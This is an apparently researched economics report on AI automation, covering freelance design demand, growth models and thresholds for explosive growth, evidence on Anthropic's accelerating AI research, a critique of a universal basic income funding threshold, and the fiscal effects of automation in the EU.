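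Academic studies offer better comparisons, but most of them concern text. The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* summarises research on job posts, which found that demand for work ChatGPT could largely take over fell by about 24% relative to other work. The losers included some kinds of web design, and the winners included jobs with explainer videos. ChatGPT could produce little besides text and code when it came out, so the result is weak evidence about illustrators or logo designers.

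Another study uses 2.26 million Upwork contracts to compare fields where language models can do much of the work, such as translation, with fields where they can do little. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, branding, logo and graphic design all have an exposure score of 0.0 because the score covers only language models, not image generators. If image generators reduced demand for logos, the study would wrongly count logo designers among the freelancers whom AI hadn't affected. It would also underestimate the harm to translators by comparing them with a group that was losing work too.

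Employment figures cover more designers than data from a freelance site, but they are even harder to interpret. *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the US has lost 200,000 creative and media jobs since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The losses coincided with the spread of AI, which isn't enough to support the title's claim that AI caused them. Interest rates and advertising budgets also changed over that period, and many of the lost jobs weren't in design.

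### Why use is wide when few commissions succeed

Most freelancers now use AI. On Fiverr, another large marketplace, 76% do, according to Huxiu. Clients appear to use it too, since they have stopped commissioning some posters. Yet the best model in July failed at five out of six whole projects. Widespread use and a high failure rate can both be true for three reasons.

Designers mostly use AI for part of a job. An illustrator might generate ten rough ideas, choose one and draw the final version by hand. This use, called augmentation, can save hours even if AI could not complete the whole commission successfully. Upwork's report *In-Demand Skills 2026* likewise says professionals are increasingly building AI work into existing fields such as video editing and web design.

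Clients will also accept work that is worse than a professional's if it is much cheaper. Suppose a café owner thinks a designer's poster is worth $200 to her business and an AI poster is worth $100. The designer charges $150 and the AI poster costs almost nothing. She gains $50 by hiring the designer and about $100 by using AI, so she uses AI. A Remote Labor Index judge comparing the two posters would mark the AI's as a failure, but the designer has still lost the commission. More than half of the projects in the index cost less than $500, the level at which Upwork sees demand falling, so designers can lose work to AI in the same part of the market where it scores poorly.

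Some of those clients later pay someone to fix the result. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, cites a Guardian report that listings for cleaning up AI output have risen by 87%. Freelancers complain that clients offer too little for this work. A percentage rise doesn't show how many such jobs there are, but in each one AI did less of the work than the client had hoped.

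The third reason is that most AI images probably don't replace human work. Suppose an online shop used to commission ten pictures a month. It now commissions eight and generates 100 more with AI for newsletters and product pages that used to have no pictures. AI makes 93% of the shop's new pictures but has replaced only 20% of its commissions. The number of AI images on a website or advertising platform is therefore a poor measure of how much work designers have lost, just as the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much work developers have lost.

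AI has probably automated less than 10% of design spending, though it may already have taken a fifth or more of the smallest jobs. This is a rough estimate based on prices in the Remote Labor Index. Half of the index's projects cost $200 or less, and together they make up at most about a sixth of the total value. If prices in the rest of the freelance design market are spread similarly, AI could take a third of the jobs in the cheaper half and remove less than 6% of what clients spend. Larger commissions are probably harder to replace because they more often involve several connected files and rounds of changes. The estimate is less certain than the ones for software and support because it rests on freelance work, and many designers are employees whose work isn't priced by the project.

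## How much automation would it take to speed up economic growth?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Some economists expect AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points to that rate over a decade, while others have built models in which growth accelerates without limit. They disagree mainly about how much the tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest of the economy, and about what happens if AI automates research as well as production.

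### Why some estimates are so small

When AI makes a set of tasks cheaper, the economy gains roughly the tasks' share of all spending (their cost share) multiplied by the percentage saved. If a country spends 5% of its money on some kind of work and AI cuts the cost by a fifth, the country saves 1% of its spending and can produce about 1% more with the same labour and capital. Economists call this rule Hulten's theorem, and they call the output from a given amount of labour and capital total factor productivity.

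Acemoglu (2025) used the rule in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* for an estimate he first circulated in 2024. *AI Economics* (2026) sets out his calculation as four numbers multiplied together: the share of tasks AI can do, weighted by wages (about 20%); the share of those tasks on which using AI would be profitable (23%); labour's share of costs (just over half); and the saving in labour (27%). The result is a gain of roughly 0.7% over ten years, so AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

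The 27% is the most dated of these numbers. It is the average of a 14% gain from the working-paper version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' customer support study and a 40% gain from an experiment on writing. Both studies tested tools that are now more than three years old.

The four numbers multiply, so changing several at once makes a large difference. If AI could do 40% of tasks, as Arnon estimates, firms found it worth using on 69% of those, and it saved 54% of the labour, the gain would be 12 times as large, or about 8% over the decade. In a 2024 reply cited by Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year.

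In both estimates, the gain is proportional to the cost share, so neither involves a threshold. The rule works only for fairly small changes, because a task's cost share changes once the task becomes almost free. Acemoglu also counts only the work that AI does directly. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this leaves out the most important channels, such as research, where wider use of computing-intensive methods could by itself double productivity growth.

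### How bottleneck tasks limit large gains

Suppose AI provides unlimited output from tasks with a cost share of *a*, while the labour and machines on all other tasks stay as they were. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, Jones and Tonetti show that total output rises by a factor of:

(1 − *a*)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Their model raises the quantity of each task to the power (σ − 1)/σ and adds up the results. Each task's share of that sum equals its share of costs. When σ is below 1, the power is negative, so a task in unlimited supply adds nothing to the sum. If tasks with a combined cost share of *a* become unlimited, 1 − *a* of the original sum remains, and reversing the power converts it back into output.

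With σ at 0.5, the factor is 1/(1 − *a*). Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes bottlenecks tighter. Unlimited output from a third of the economy, equal to about half of all paid labour, would then raise GDP by less than a fifth.

These results assume that the people AI replaces add nothing elsewhere. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) instead lets labour and machines move to the remaining tasks. If 100 people do all the work and AI takes over the tasks of 20, those 20 can join the other 80, and each remaining task gets a quarter more labour. This multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − *a*), whatever the value of σ. The table shows the total effect, with 1 meaning no change.

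| Cost share in unlimited supply | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.35 | 2.69 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.68 | 26.8 |

The real effect of workers changing jobs probably lies between the two extremes. A support agent can move to another office job fairly quickly, but a graphic designer would need years of training to become an electrician.

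The value of σ matters at least as much, and nobody has measured it well for tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States, which is a related but different quantity. If σ were 0.75, unlimited output from a third of the economy would more than triple GDP, even if no workers moved to the rest.

### From a one-off gain to a growth rate

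The factors in the table are one-off gains, so their effect on annual growth depends on how many years they are spread over. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth "explosive" if world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30% in a year. The next table uses the same formulas to calculate the share of costs that AI would have to take over within ten years, starting from zero, to reach a given growth rate in an economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year.

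| Average growth over the decade | σ = 0.5, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.3, nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 9% | 18% | 13% | 36% |
| 30% a year | 70% | 91% | 82% | 99.7% |

Doubling the growth rate for a decade therefore takes far less automation than explosive growth does. But these shares are minimums, because they assume AI makes each automated task so cheap and plentiful that it no longer limits output. A chatbot that halves the cost of processing a refund doesn't meet that standard. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI adds only nine times the human input on each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

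*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) finds that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth settles at a steady rate, even as the automated share approaches 100%. Growth in the model depends on the pace of automation and only a little on the share already automated. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and workers can move freely between tasks, the share of tasks not yet automated has to shrink by 1% a year to produce annual growth of about 2%, and by about 12% a year to produce growth of 30%.

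Jones and Tonetti's history of the US private sector fits that result. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people shrank by 1.6% to 1.9% a year in each period, and growth did not speed up sharply. They also estimate that 87% of total factor productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if automation had stopped that year. The data are the weak point, because they asked ChatGPT which tasks industries had automated and when, which they describe as a "heroic measurement".

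Automation may also slow down as it proceeds. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that learns each task from data the economy produces while performing it. AI can quickly take over tasks that have plenty of data, or that can use data from similar tasks. The share of tasks not yet automated then shrinks by a smaller percentage each year, because people stay cheaper than AI at tasks for which it has little data. When the model lets the economy keep adding capital, however, growth still explodes eventually.

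### Automating production

A bakery that buys a second oven gains little unless it also hires a second baker. Across the economy, a shortage of workers normally limits the gains from investing in machines in the same way, which limits growth. If machines could do every job, including the baker's, some of the extra output could pay for more machines, which would produce still more output. Trammell and Korinek, who review models of economies in which AI can do essentially all work, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did the research, while automating research alone might not.

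In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, which assumes no technological progress, the economy grows more than 30% a year if it invests 20% of its output and an AI system that replaces an average US worker costs less than about $15,000 to build. They calculated roughly that cost from 2023 chip prices and a middle estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. With a high-end estimate, the cost is ten times as much, and growth that fast looks unlikely at 2023 chip prices. Neither figure includes the robots that many jobs would require.

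Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, later built *GATE* (2025), a larger model with an online simulator. In the model, investment in chips and software increases the computing power available to AI, adjusted for better algorithms. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks and do more of each. This raises output, part of which is spent on more computing power. Users can choose whether displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force.

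*GATE* requires the user to enter how much computing power full automation would take, so it can't be used to estimate that number. It calculates what would follow if that number were right. It also assumes a fixed list of tasks, which AI automates in order of how much computing power they need, and it doesn't distinguish physical from mental work. These simplifications matter for software and support because AI might automate most of the computer work in those fields long before it can do physical work such as boiler repair.

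### Automating research

Research can speed up growth by improving every later round of production and research, but ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on AI, the first doubling of its quality takes 12 months, and each doubling makes it work twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months, the third takes just under 7, and without physical limits an infinite number would fit into four years. If each needs 2.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 15 months and progress slows down. In this example, progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last.

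Erdil and Besiroglu work out a similar condition for the whole economy, assuming AI can replace workers in both production and research. Using a published estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, they calculate that growth accelerates if doubling the stock of machines and AI workers raises output by at least 60% with technology unchanged. Most growth models assume that doubling all inputs doubles output, so the condition is fairly easy to meet once AI can replace people throughout the economy, but reaching that level of automation is difficult.

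Jones and Tonetti simulate the path to explosive growth with a model in which automation produces more ideas, and ideas improve machines, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving relative to people as fast as they have in private business since 1950, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their previous trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060. This explosion happens only when machines take over the last bottleneck tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve.

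Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5% a year by introspection. This is a weak point, because AI-assisted research could also make people more productive at the tasks they keep. A nurse with much better diagnostic equipment can treat more patients even if no machine replaces her.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth could accelerate much faster. In its model, discoveries in one research sector, such as software, make research in others, such as hardware, more productive. Higher output also funds more research in every sector. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to recent AI trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks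 don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

The results differ partly because of where automation happens. Jones and Tonetti model a single process that automates production and research together, so work that is hard to automate, such as nursing and electrical work, slows research too. Davidson and colleagues let software research be automated ahead of the rest of the economy. This is closer to what AI companies are doing, but the results could be further off if the assumptions about how useful better software is to other sectors are wrong. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for better chip designs and 80% for making more chips. These probabilities are judgements based on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors that was forthcoming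 at the time.

Having more AI researchers may also help less than the standard growth models predict, because some research has to happen in sequence. In those models, each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that even a million AI scientists would have to wait for an experiment to finish before using its result. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce an explosion, but a later one.

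In one model, automating more research can eventually make discoveries smaller. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, assume that firms innovate by combining existing ideas. AI at first encourages firms to combine ideas from distant fields, which is risky but leads to bigger advances. But AI also helps their competitors, so each invention earns profits for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Under certain conditions, once the automated share of research tasks passes some level, firms return to safer, smaller improvements. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of scientific papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5%.

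| Model | Threshold for much faster growth | Assumptions that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | None, since gains rise in proportion to cost share and savings | AI doesn't speed up research |
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | 100% of tasks in production and research, or fewer if tasks substitute for one another more easily | Machines' productivity at each task stays constant |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About $15,000 for each AI worker | AI can replace any worker, and the economy invests 20% of output |
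| *GATE* | The computing power needed for full automation, which the user chooses | A fixed list of tasks, with physical and mental work treated alike |
| Jones and Tonetti | 100% of tasks, with slow acceleration before that | σ of 0.3, and people improve by 0.5% a year |
| Davidson and colleagues | Feedback stronger than diminishing returns, which 100% of software research and 5% of other sectors achieve in one simulation | AI trends continue, and automation outpaces bottlenecks |

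### Evidence from Anthropic

Until recently, economists had little evidence on whether AI speeds up research on AI. The best evidence now comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

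METR concluded that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had probably improved at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, the rise was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

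METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but regards this estimate as very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in the computing power for training models. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) offers computing power for experiments as another possible explanation. In Tadepalli's model, the rate of progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. If AI doubles effective labour, progress speeds up by about 46%. If the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, so that new ideas don't have to wait to be tested, the rate of progress doubles.

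On this view, AI itself accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration. Even so, if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, the acceleration wouldn't have happened without AI. But it also couldn't continue without a growing supply of chips, which the simplest software feedback loop doesn't need.

The pace of improvement roughly doubled even though people still did most of the research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August and did none of it fully autonomously. If AI's only effect had been to remove a quarter of the work, research would have become only a third faster. The remaining gain presumably came from AI's help with tasks that people still led, from extra computing power and from other causes. AI can therefore speed up research considerably by helping people, well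 before it automates their work.

Anthropic has its own threshold for research, which it calls dramatic acceleration. Under the company's safety policy, progress must reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Four days later, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. Cotra adds that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounded, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

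None of this measures economic growth. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and doubling the pace of model improvement doesn't double economic growth. Anthropic's redactions also make METR's evidence hard for outsiders to check.

### Could growth jump while the automated share is low?

People who expect a sudden jump in growth point out that research is a small part of the economy. If AI automated all software research tomorrow, the automated share of all work would hardly change, yet in Davidson and colleagues' simulation a growth explosion could be six years away. Jones and Tonetti's own results support part of this argument. In their slower simulation, growth looks almost the same for 75 years whether it later explodes or fades, so steady growth today doesn't rule out either outcome.

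*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts that weak links matter but argues that they will not last as long as Jones assumes. It reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario in a later version of his work. The paper predicts at least 30%, because it expects automation to come sooner than he does.

Economists on the other side say the gains must pass through the rest of the economy before they appear in GDP. Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once AI removes the vast majority of weak links, in both research and production. For example, a better model can propose a new drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trial still takes years. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) identifies this as the main reason for the disagreement, and cites economists' forecasts that output will be only 4% higher by 2040.

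The evidence from Anthropic supports the optimists about research, since AI progress sped up with only a modest part of the work automated, but the bottleneck formula supports the economists about GDP. Even with workers free to move and σ at 0.5, AI would have to take over about 9% of the economy's costs within a decade to double growth, and 70% to make it explosive. Growth could therefore jump while the automated share is still low, but the share would have to be rising very quickly, unless AI also makes people much more productive at their remaining tasks. The yearly change in the automated share is therefore a better warning sign of a jump than its level.

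## How productive would AI have to be to fund a payment to every adult?

A universal basic income is a regular payment that a government makes to every adult, whether or not they work. If AI takes over paid work, more of a country's income goes to the owners of machines and software and less to workers, so one proposal is to fund the payment from the owners' share. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025, revised in 2026 as *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*), Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated how productive AI would have to be to fully fund the payment this way. His central estimate for the United States is that AI must be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. The estimate doesn't hold up, because it would require the owners of automated capital to earn almost twice the country's total income.

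### The payment and the formula

Nayebi's example is a payment of $1,000 a month to every US adult, which would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, or 11% of GDP. He deliberately assumes harsh conditions, in which AI does all the work it can automate, no new jobs appear, and the government introduces no new taxes. The money has to come from the government's existing claim on the income from AI capital, meaning the chips, software and robots that do automated tasks.

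The unknown is the capability multiple, γ, which is AI's productivity on automatable tasks divided by that of earlier automation. AI is no better than older machines and software at γ = 1, while at γ = 5 the same amount of capital is assumed to do five times as much of the same work.

| Symbol | Meaning | US value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/Y | Cost of the payment as a share of GDP | 0.11 | $12,000 a year for each adult |
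| Θ | Public capture, the share of income from AI capital that government obtains | 0.145 | Effective federal corporate tax rate of 13–16% |
| c | Share of that income lost to running, training and overseeing AI | 0.60 | An estimate that OpenAI's gross margin is about 40% |
| α | Share of tasks that machines can automate | 0.42 | Employers' predictions |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.66 | Midpoint of estimates for capital and labour |
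| K/Y | Value of all capital divided by a year's GDP | 3.28 | US saving, growth and depreciation rates |
| A | General productivity | 1.08 | US productivity index, projected to 2025 |

The payment is affordable once γ reaches:

γ* = [ (B/Y) / (Θ × (1 − c) × S₁) ]^σ

where S₁ = α^(1/σ) × (A × K/Y)^(1 − 1/σ)

S₁, the share of GDP that goes to the owners of automated capital when γ is 1, is 14% with the values in the table. The government gets 14.5% of what remains after costs, which is 5.8% of capital income, so at γ = 1 it collects about 0.8% of GDP. To pay out 11% of GDP, it needs about 13.5 times as much. Capital's share rises in proportion to γ raised to the power 1/σ, which is about 1.515, so γ would have to be 5.6.

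Nayebi also gives two cases with lower thresholds. If public capture rises to one-third, the threshold falls to 3.2. If capture stays at 14.5% but the payment is only 5% of GDP, or roughly $5,500 a year for each adult, the threshold is 3.3. The choice of σ matters less here than it does for growth. Recalculating the central case across the published range for σ, from 0.45 to 0.87, gives thresholds between 6.4 and 4.9.

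### Capital income larger than the economy

This check isn't in the paper, but it uses only the paper's budget condition. Public income is Θ × (1 − c) multiplied by the capital income share, so the share needed to pay for the transfer is 0.11 / (0.145 × 0.40), or about 1.9. Owners of automated capital would have to receive 190% of GDP, which is impossible because GDP is the total of everybody's income, including wages.

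| Case | Public capture | Payment, share of GDP | Nayebi's threshold | Capital income needed, share of GDP (not in the paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 14.5% | 11% | 5.6 | 190% |
| Higher capture | 33.3% | 11% | 3.2 | 83% |
| Smaller payment | 14.5% | 5% | 3.3 | 86% |

The problem arises in the appendix's proof of the threshold, where Nayebi holds the ratio of capital to GDP fixed at its long-run value and writes the capital income share as a formula that rises without limit as γ rises. The proof does not cap the share at 100%. With the ratio at 3.28, the share reaches 100% of GDP when γ is about 3.65, and above that labour's share would have to be negative. No economy in the model can therefore have both a γ of 5.6 and a capital-to-GDP ratio of 3.28.

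If the ratio could change, the capital share would approach 100% without reaching it, so at today's capture rate and the assumed costs, public income could never exceed 5.8% of GDP. That is about half of the proposed payment, and even that would require wages to disappear almost completely. On these assumptions, no level of productivity, including the 5.6, is high enough to fund the payment.

The other two cases are arithmetically possible but extreme, since they leave only 17% and 14% of GDP for wages. For comparison, capital receives about 48% of income in the European Union. If the US share were similar and all of it counted as AI income, paying out 11% of GDP with costs at 60% would require a public capture rate of about 57%, four times the current rate. At the same costs, a capture rate below 27.5% could not fund the payment, however the country divided its income.

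### How γ enters the model

A second difficulty is how γ affects output. Most growth models treat better machines as equivalent to more machines. Nayebi considered multiplying capital by γ in this way but rejected it because, when σ is below 1, the effect on capital's share "would enter as γ_t^ρ and shrink toward zero", where ρ = 1 − 1/σ is negative. This happens because of the bottleneck effect, in which spending moves to the tasks that AI hasn't made cheap. Under the standard approach, raising γ from 1 to 5.6 would cut the capital share from 14% to about 6%, and the government would collect a smaller share of GDP.

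He instead lets γ increase the weight of automated tasks in the economy. This raises capital's share, as his argument requires, but it also lowers GDP in his equation, which he doesn't discuss. When tasks depend on each other, giving the automated ones more weight means that each unit of GDP takes more automated work, so the same capital and labour produce less. With the paper's own production function and US values, doubling γ from 1 to 2 would reduce GDP by about 36%, even though an AI system that does twice as much work should not make a country poorer.

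The formula depends only on γ multiplied by α, so a higher γ has the same effect as a larger automated share. In the central case the product is 5.6 × 0.42, or about 2.35, as if machines did 235% of the economy's tasks. This suggests a more sensible reading of the argument, in which capital's share of income can rise a long way if machines take over more tasks from people, but there is much less reason to expect it to rise just because machines get better at tasks they already do.

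### Taxes, running costs and monopoly

The paper is more useful as a guide to which policies matter. Higher public capture lowers the threshold, with diminishing returns above about 50%, and higher costs raise it. In the first version of the paper, Nayebi found that at today's capture rate the threshold was about 5 if costs were half of AI income and about 8 if they were three-quarters. Raising capture to one-third lowered these to roughly 3 and 5. The last of these cases fails the same check as the headline result, because it needs capital income of 132% of GDP.

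Capture means the money actually collected, which may be much less than the official tax rate suggests. Raising the official rate may not raise Θ if the tax drives AI companies abroad, discourages useful investment or is offset by subsidies. For this reason, Nayebi doesn't estimate the best tax rate. The cost figure is also uncertain, because it applies one company's estimated gross margin to income from automated tasks across the whole economy.

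The threshold is lower when fewer companies sell AI. Competition lowers prices, so customers keep most of the benefit, whereas a monopoly earns large profits that a government can tax. With the central US values, the formula gives a threshold of about 3.4 for a monopoly, 5.2 for five equal companies and 5.6 under perfect competition. But the monopoly figure assumes pure profit of 100% of GDP on top of capital income of about 90% of GDP. Together these exceed GDP, so the lower threshold is no more achievable than the original. Nayebi says he isn't endorsing monopoly, which could leave the public dependent on one supplier and give that supplier political power.

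### Where the 42% comes from

The automatable share of 0.42 is a prediction by employers from the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023*, which surveyed 803 companies with more than 11.3 million employees between them. The companies estimated that machines of all kinds, not only AI, were doing 34% of their tasks, and they expected that share to reach 42% by 2027.

Employers had overestimated automation before. In the 2020 edition, they expected machines to do 47% of tasks by 2025, but the share rose by only one percentage point over the next three years. The World Economic Forum published the 2023 report five months after ChatGPT came out, so the answers contain little information about current AI. Employers are not especially good at forecasting technology, and this time their answers could be too low.

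The World Economic Forum's newer edition, *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), drew on more than 1,000 employers with over 14 million workers. According to a summary, *WEF Future of Jobs Report 2025 Highlights*, the employers estimated that 47% of tasks were done mainly by people, 22% mainly by technology, and 30% by the two together. By 2030 they expected those shares to be 33%, 34% and 33%. The 2023 figures had no separate category for tasks that people and machines share, so the difference between that edition's 34% and the newer 22% doesn't mean that automation had fallen.

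In Nayebi's formula, setting α to the 34% that employers expect technology mainly to do by 2030 raises the central threshold from 5.6 to 6.9. Using the 22% for 2025 raises the threshold to about 10.7. Changing α doesn't affect the impossible capital share, which depends only on the payment, the capture rate and costs.

### Why an automated share is not a value of γ

Suppose the online shop used a scripted chatbot before it bought an AI agent. For every $100 spent on software and computing, the chatbot settled 100 simple refund enquiries and the agent settles 300. For those enquiries, γ is 3, whether the agent's resolution rate is 20% or 90%. Settling new kinds of enquiry would raise α instead.

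The comparison is valid only if both systems handle the same enquiries. A shop that gave its old chatbot difficult enquiries and its AI agent easy ones would measure a high γ even if the two were equally good. Nayebi therefore wants statistical agencies and independent evaluators to jointly estimate γ for each sector on a fixed basket of tasks, and to report ranges of uncertainty instead of one national score.

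Such estimates would be hard to make for software and design. Before language models, almost no machine could fix an ordinary bug from a written description or design a bathroom, so there is often no earlier automation to compare AI with. If an AI agent does in an hour what takes a person an eight-hour day, that doesn't mean γ is 8, because γ measures productivity relative to earlier machines, not people.

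Time savings don't belong in γ either, because Nayebi represents augmentation with a separate symbol, ψ, which multiplies what a worker produces. He gives a ψ of about 1.14 for the support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' field study and about 1.4 for a writing experiment. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff estimated is also a value of ψ. Augmentation can raise wages, profits or both, but the worker still gets paid for the task, so the income from it doesn't move to AI capital as the model requires.

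Even a sound estimate for one field would cover only part of γ, which is an average over all automated tasks in the economy, including those factory robots do.

### The crossing dates in the first version

The 2025 version estimated when AI would cross the threshold. Nayebi assumed that γ was 1 in 2025, meaning that AI had not yet added anything overall to earlier automation, and then tried four rates of improvement. AI would cross the threshold around 2028 if γ doubled every year, 2031 if it doubled every two years, 2038 if it doubled every five years, and 2052 if it doubled every ten years.

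Reaching 5.6 from 1 takes about two and a half doublings, so these dates follow mostly from the assumed doubling rates. Those rates came from different measurements. METR had found that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete doubled about every seven months. AI chips had doubled in speed roughly every 2.3 years. The third rate, a doubling about every nine years, came from the growth of computing power and its effect on language models' prediction errors. None of these rates measures output per unit of capital, and an agent that can complete longer tasks may cost more per task.

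The current version drops the dates. Nayebi now argues that governments can't manage the issue with "a single benchmark score or countdown date" and should track capability, public capture, costs, competition and workers' gains together. The change is an improvement because it makes clear that a government could fail to fund the payment even if AI became very capable.

### What governments lose when wages shrink

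Nayebi's budget condition counts the money a government gains from AI capital but leaves out the income tax and social contributions the government loses when people earn less. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) study that loss for the 27 European Union countries in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. They ask whether automation would make it easier or harder to pay for existing public services, such as schools and hospitals, at current tax rates. They don't consider a universal payment.

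EU governments tax labour income at an average of 37.0% and capital income at an average of 19.6%. When €100 of income moves from workers to the owners of capital, governments collect €17.40 less tax unless the economy also grows. Growth brings in more tax, but people may also want better schools and hospitals as they get richer. Public services are labour-intensive, so they become relatively expensive when wages rise.

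Bastani and colleagues simulate a rise of 5 percentage points in the share of private-sector tasks that machines do, and half that rise in public services. Each newly automated task is 20% cheaper at first. The table shows the change in the deficit before interest payments, in percentage points of value added, a measure close to GDP.

| | Public services grow with demand | Public services stay the same size |
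|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Effect of public-service spending on the deficit | +0.09 | −2.45 |
| Effect of taxes on the deficit | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| Total change in the deficit | +0.87 | −1.54 |

Although the economy grows by an eighth, the public finances get worse unless governments hold back spending on services. This happens even if schools and hospitals automate as quickly as private firms, in which case the deficit rises slightly more, by 0.92 points. In the main scenario, public services can still grow by 7.3% without increasing the deficit, compared with 11.3% if they follow demand in full.

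These figures come from a model in which everybody keeps a job and wages rise, so they leave out extra unemployment benefits. If governments raise cash benefits only in line with prices or wages, benefits shrink relative to the economy by enough to offset the increase in the deficit. Augmentation also increases the deficit if it helps private firms more than public services and those services grow with demand.

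The simulated tax loss implies that about 4.5% of value added moves from wages to capital. By that measure, governments collect about 0.9 points more from capital and 1.7 points less from labour. A calculation like Nayebi's includes the added revenue from capital but omits the lost revenue from labour.

The omission would matter far more at his thresholds. With one-third capture, capital has to receive 83% of GDP. If the EU's wage share fell from 52% to the remaining 17%, taxes on labour at current rates would fall by about 13% of GDP, which is more than the payment costs. This rough calculation combines an American threshold with European taxes and does not appear in either paper. A much richer economy could run today's schools and hospitals with a smaller share of its income. But a government that relied on the 3.2 would probably need most or all of the new money to replace lost wage taxes.

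How much a country can pay out also depends on who owns the AI. Bastani and colleagues find that when foreigners own the additional capital, the deficit rises even if public services stay the same size, because income paid abroad isn't subject to consumption tax and may not be subject to capital tax. A country that buys most of its AI from American companies could thus automate as much work as the United States and have much less to pay out. Nayebi says the country where an AI company has its headquarters doesn't have the only legitimate claim to its profits.

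## Could automation cut workers' spending enough to shrink the economy?

Wages pay for much of what companies sell, so automation that turns wages into profits can reduce companies' sales, just as it reduces tax revenue. In some models, this loss of sales leads firms to automate more than is good for them, or traps a region in a slump. None of the models has a threshold estimated from data. Whether a real economy would shrink depends largely on what the owners of AI do with their gains and on how central banks and governments respond.

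### Ten firms and one lost wage

Suppose ten firms each employ 100 people at $1,000 a week, and AI can do any of the jobs for $300. A firm that replaces one worker saves $700 a week. She recovers 30% of her old pay through a new job or benefits, so her income falls by $700. She used to spend half her income on the ten firms' products, so together they lose $350 in sales. The firm that replaced her loses a tenth of that, or $35, and its nine competitors lose the other $315.

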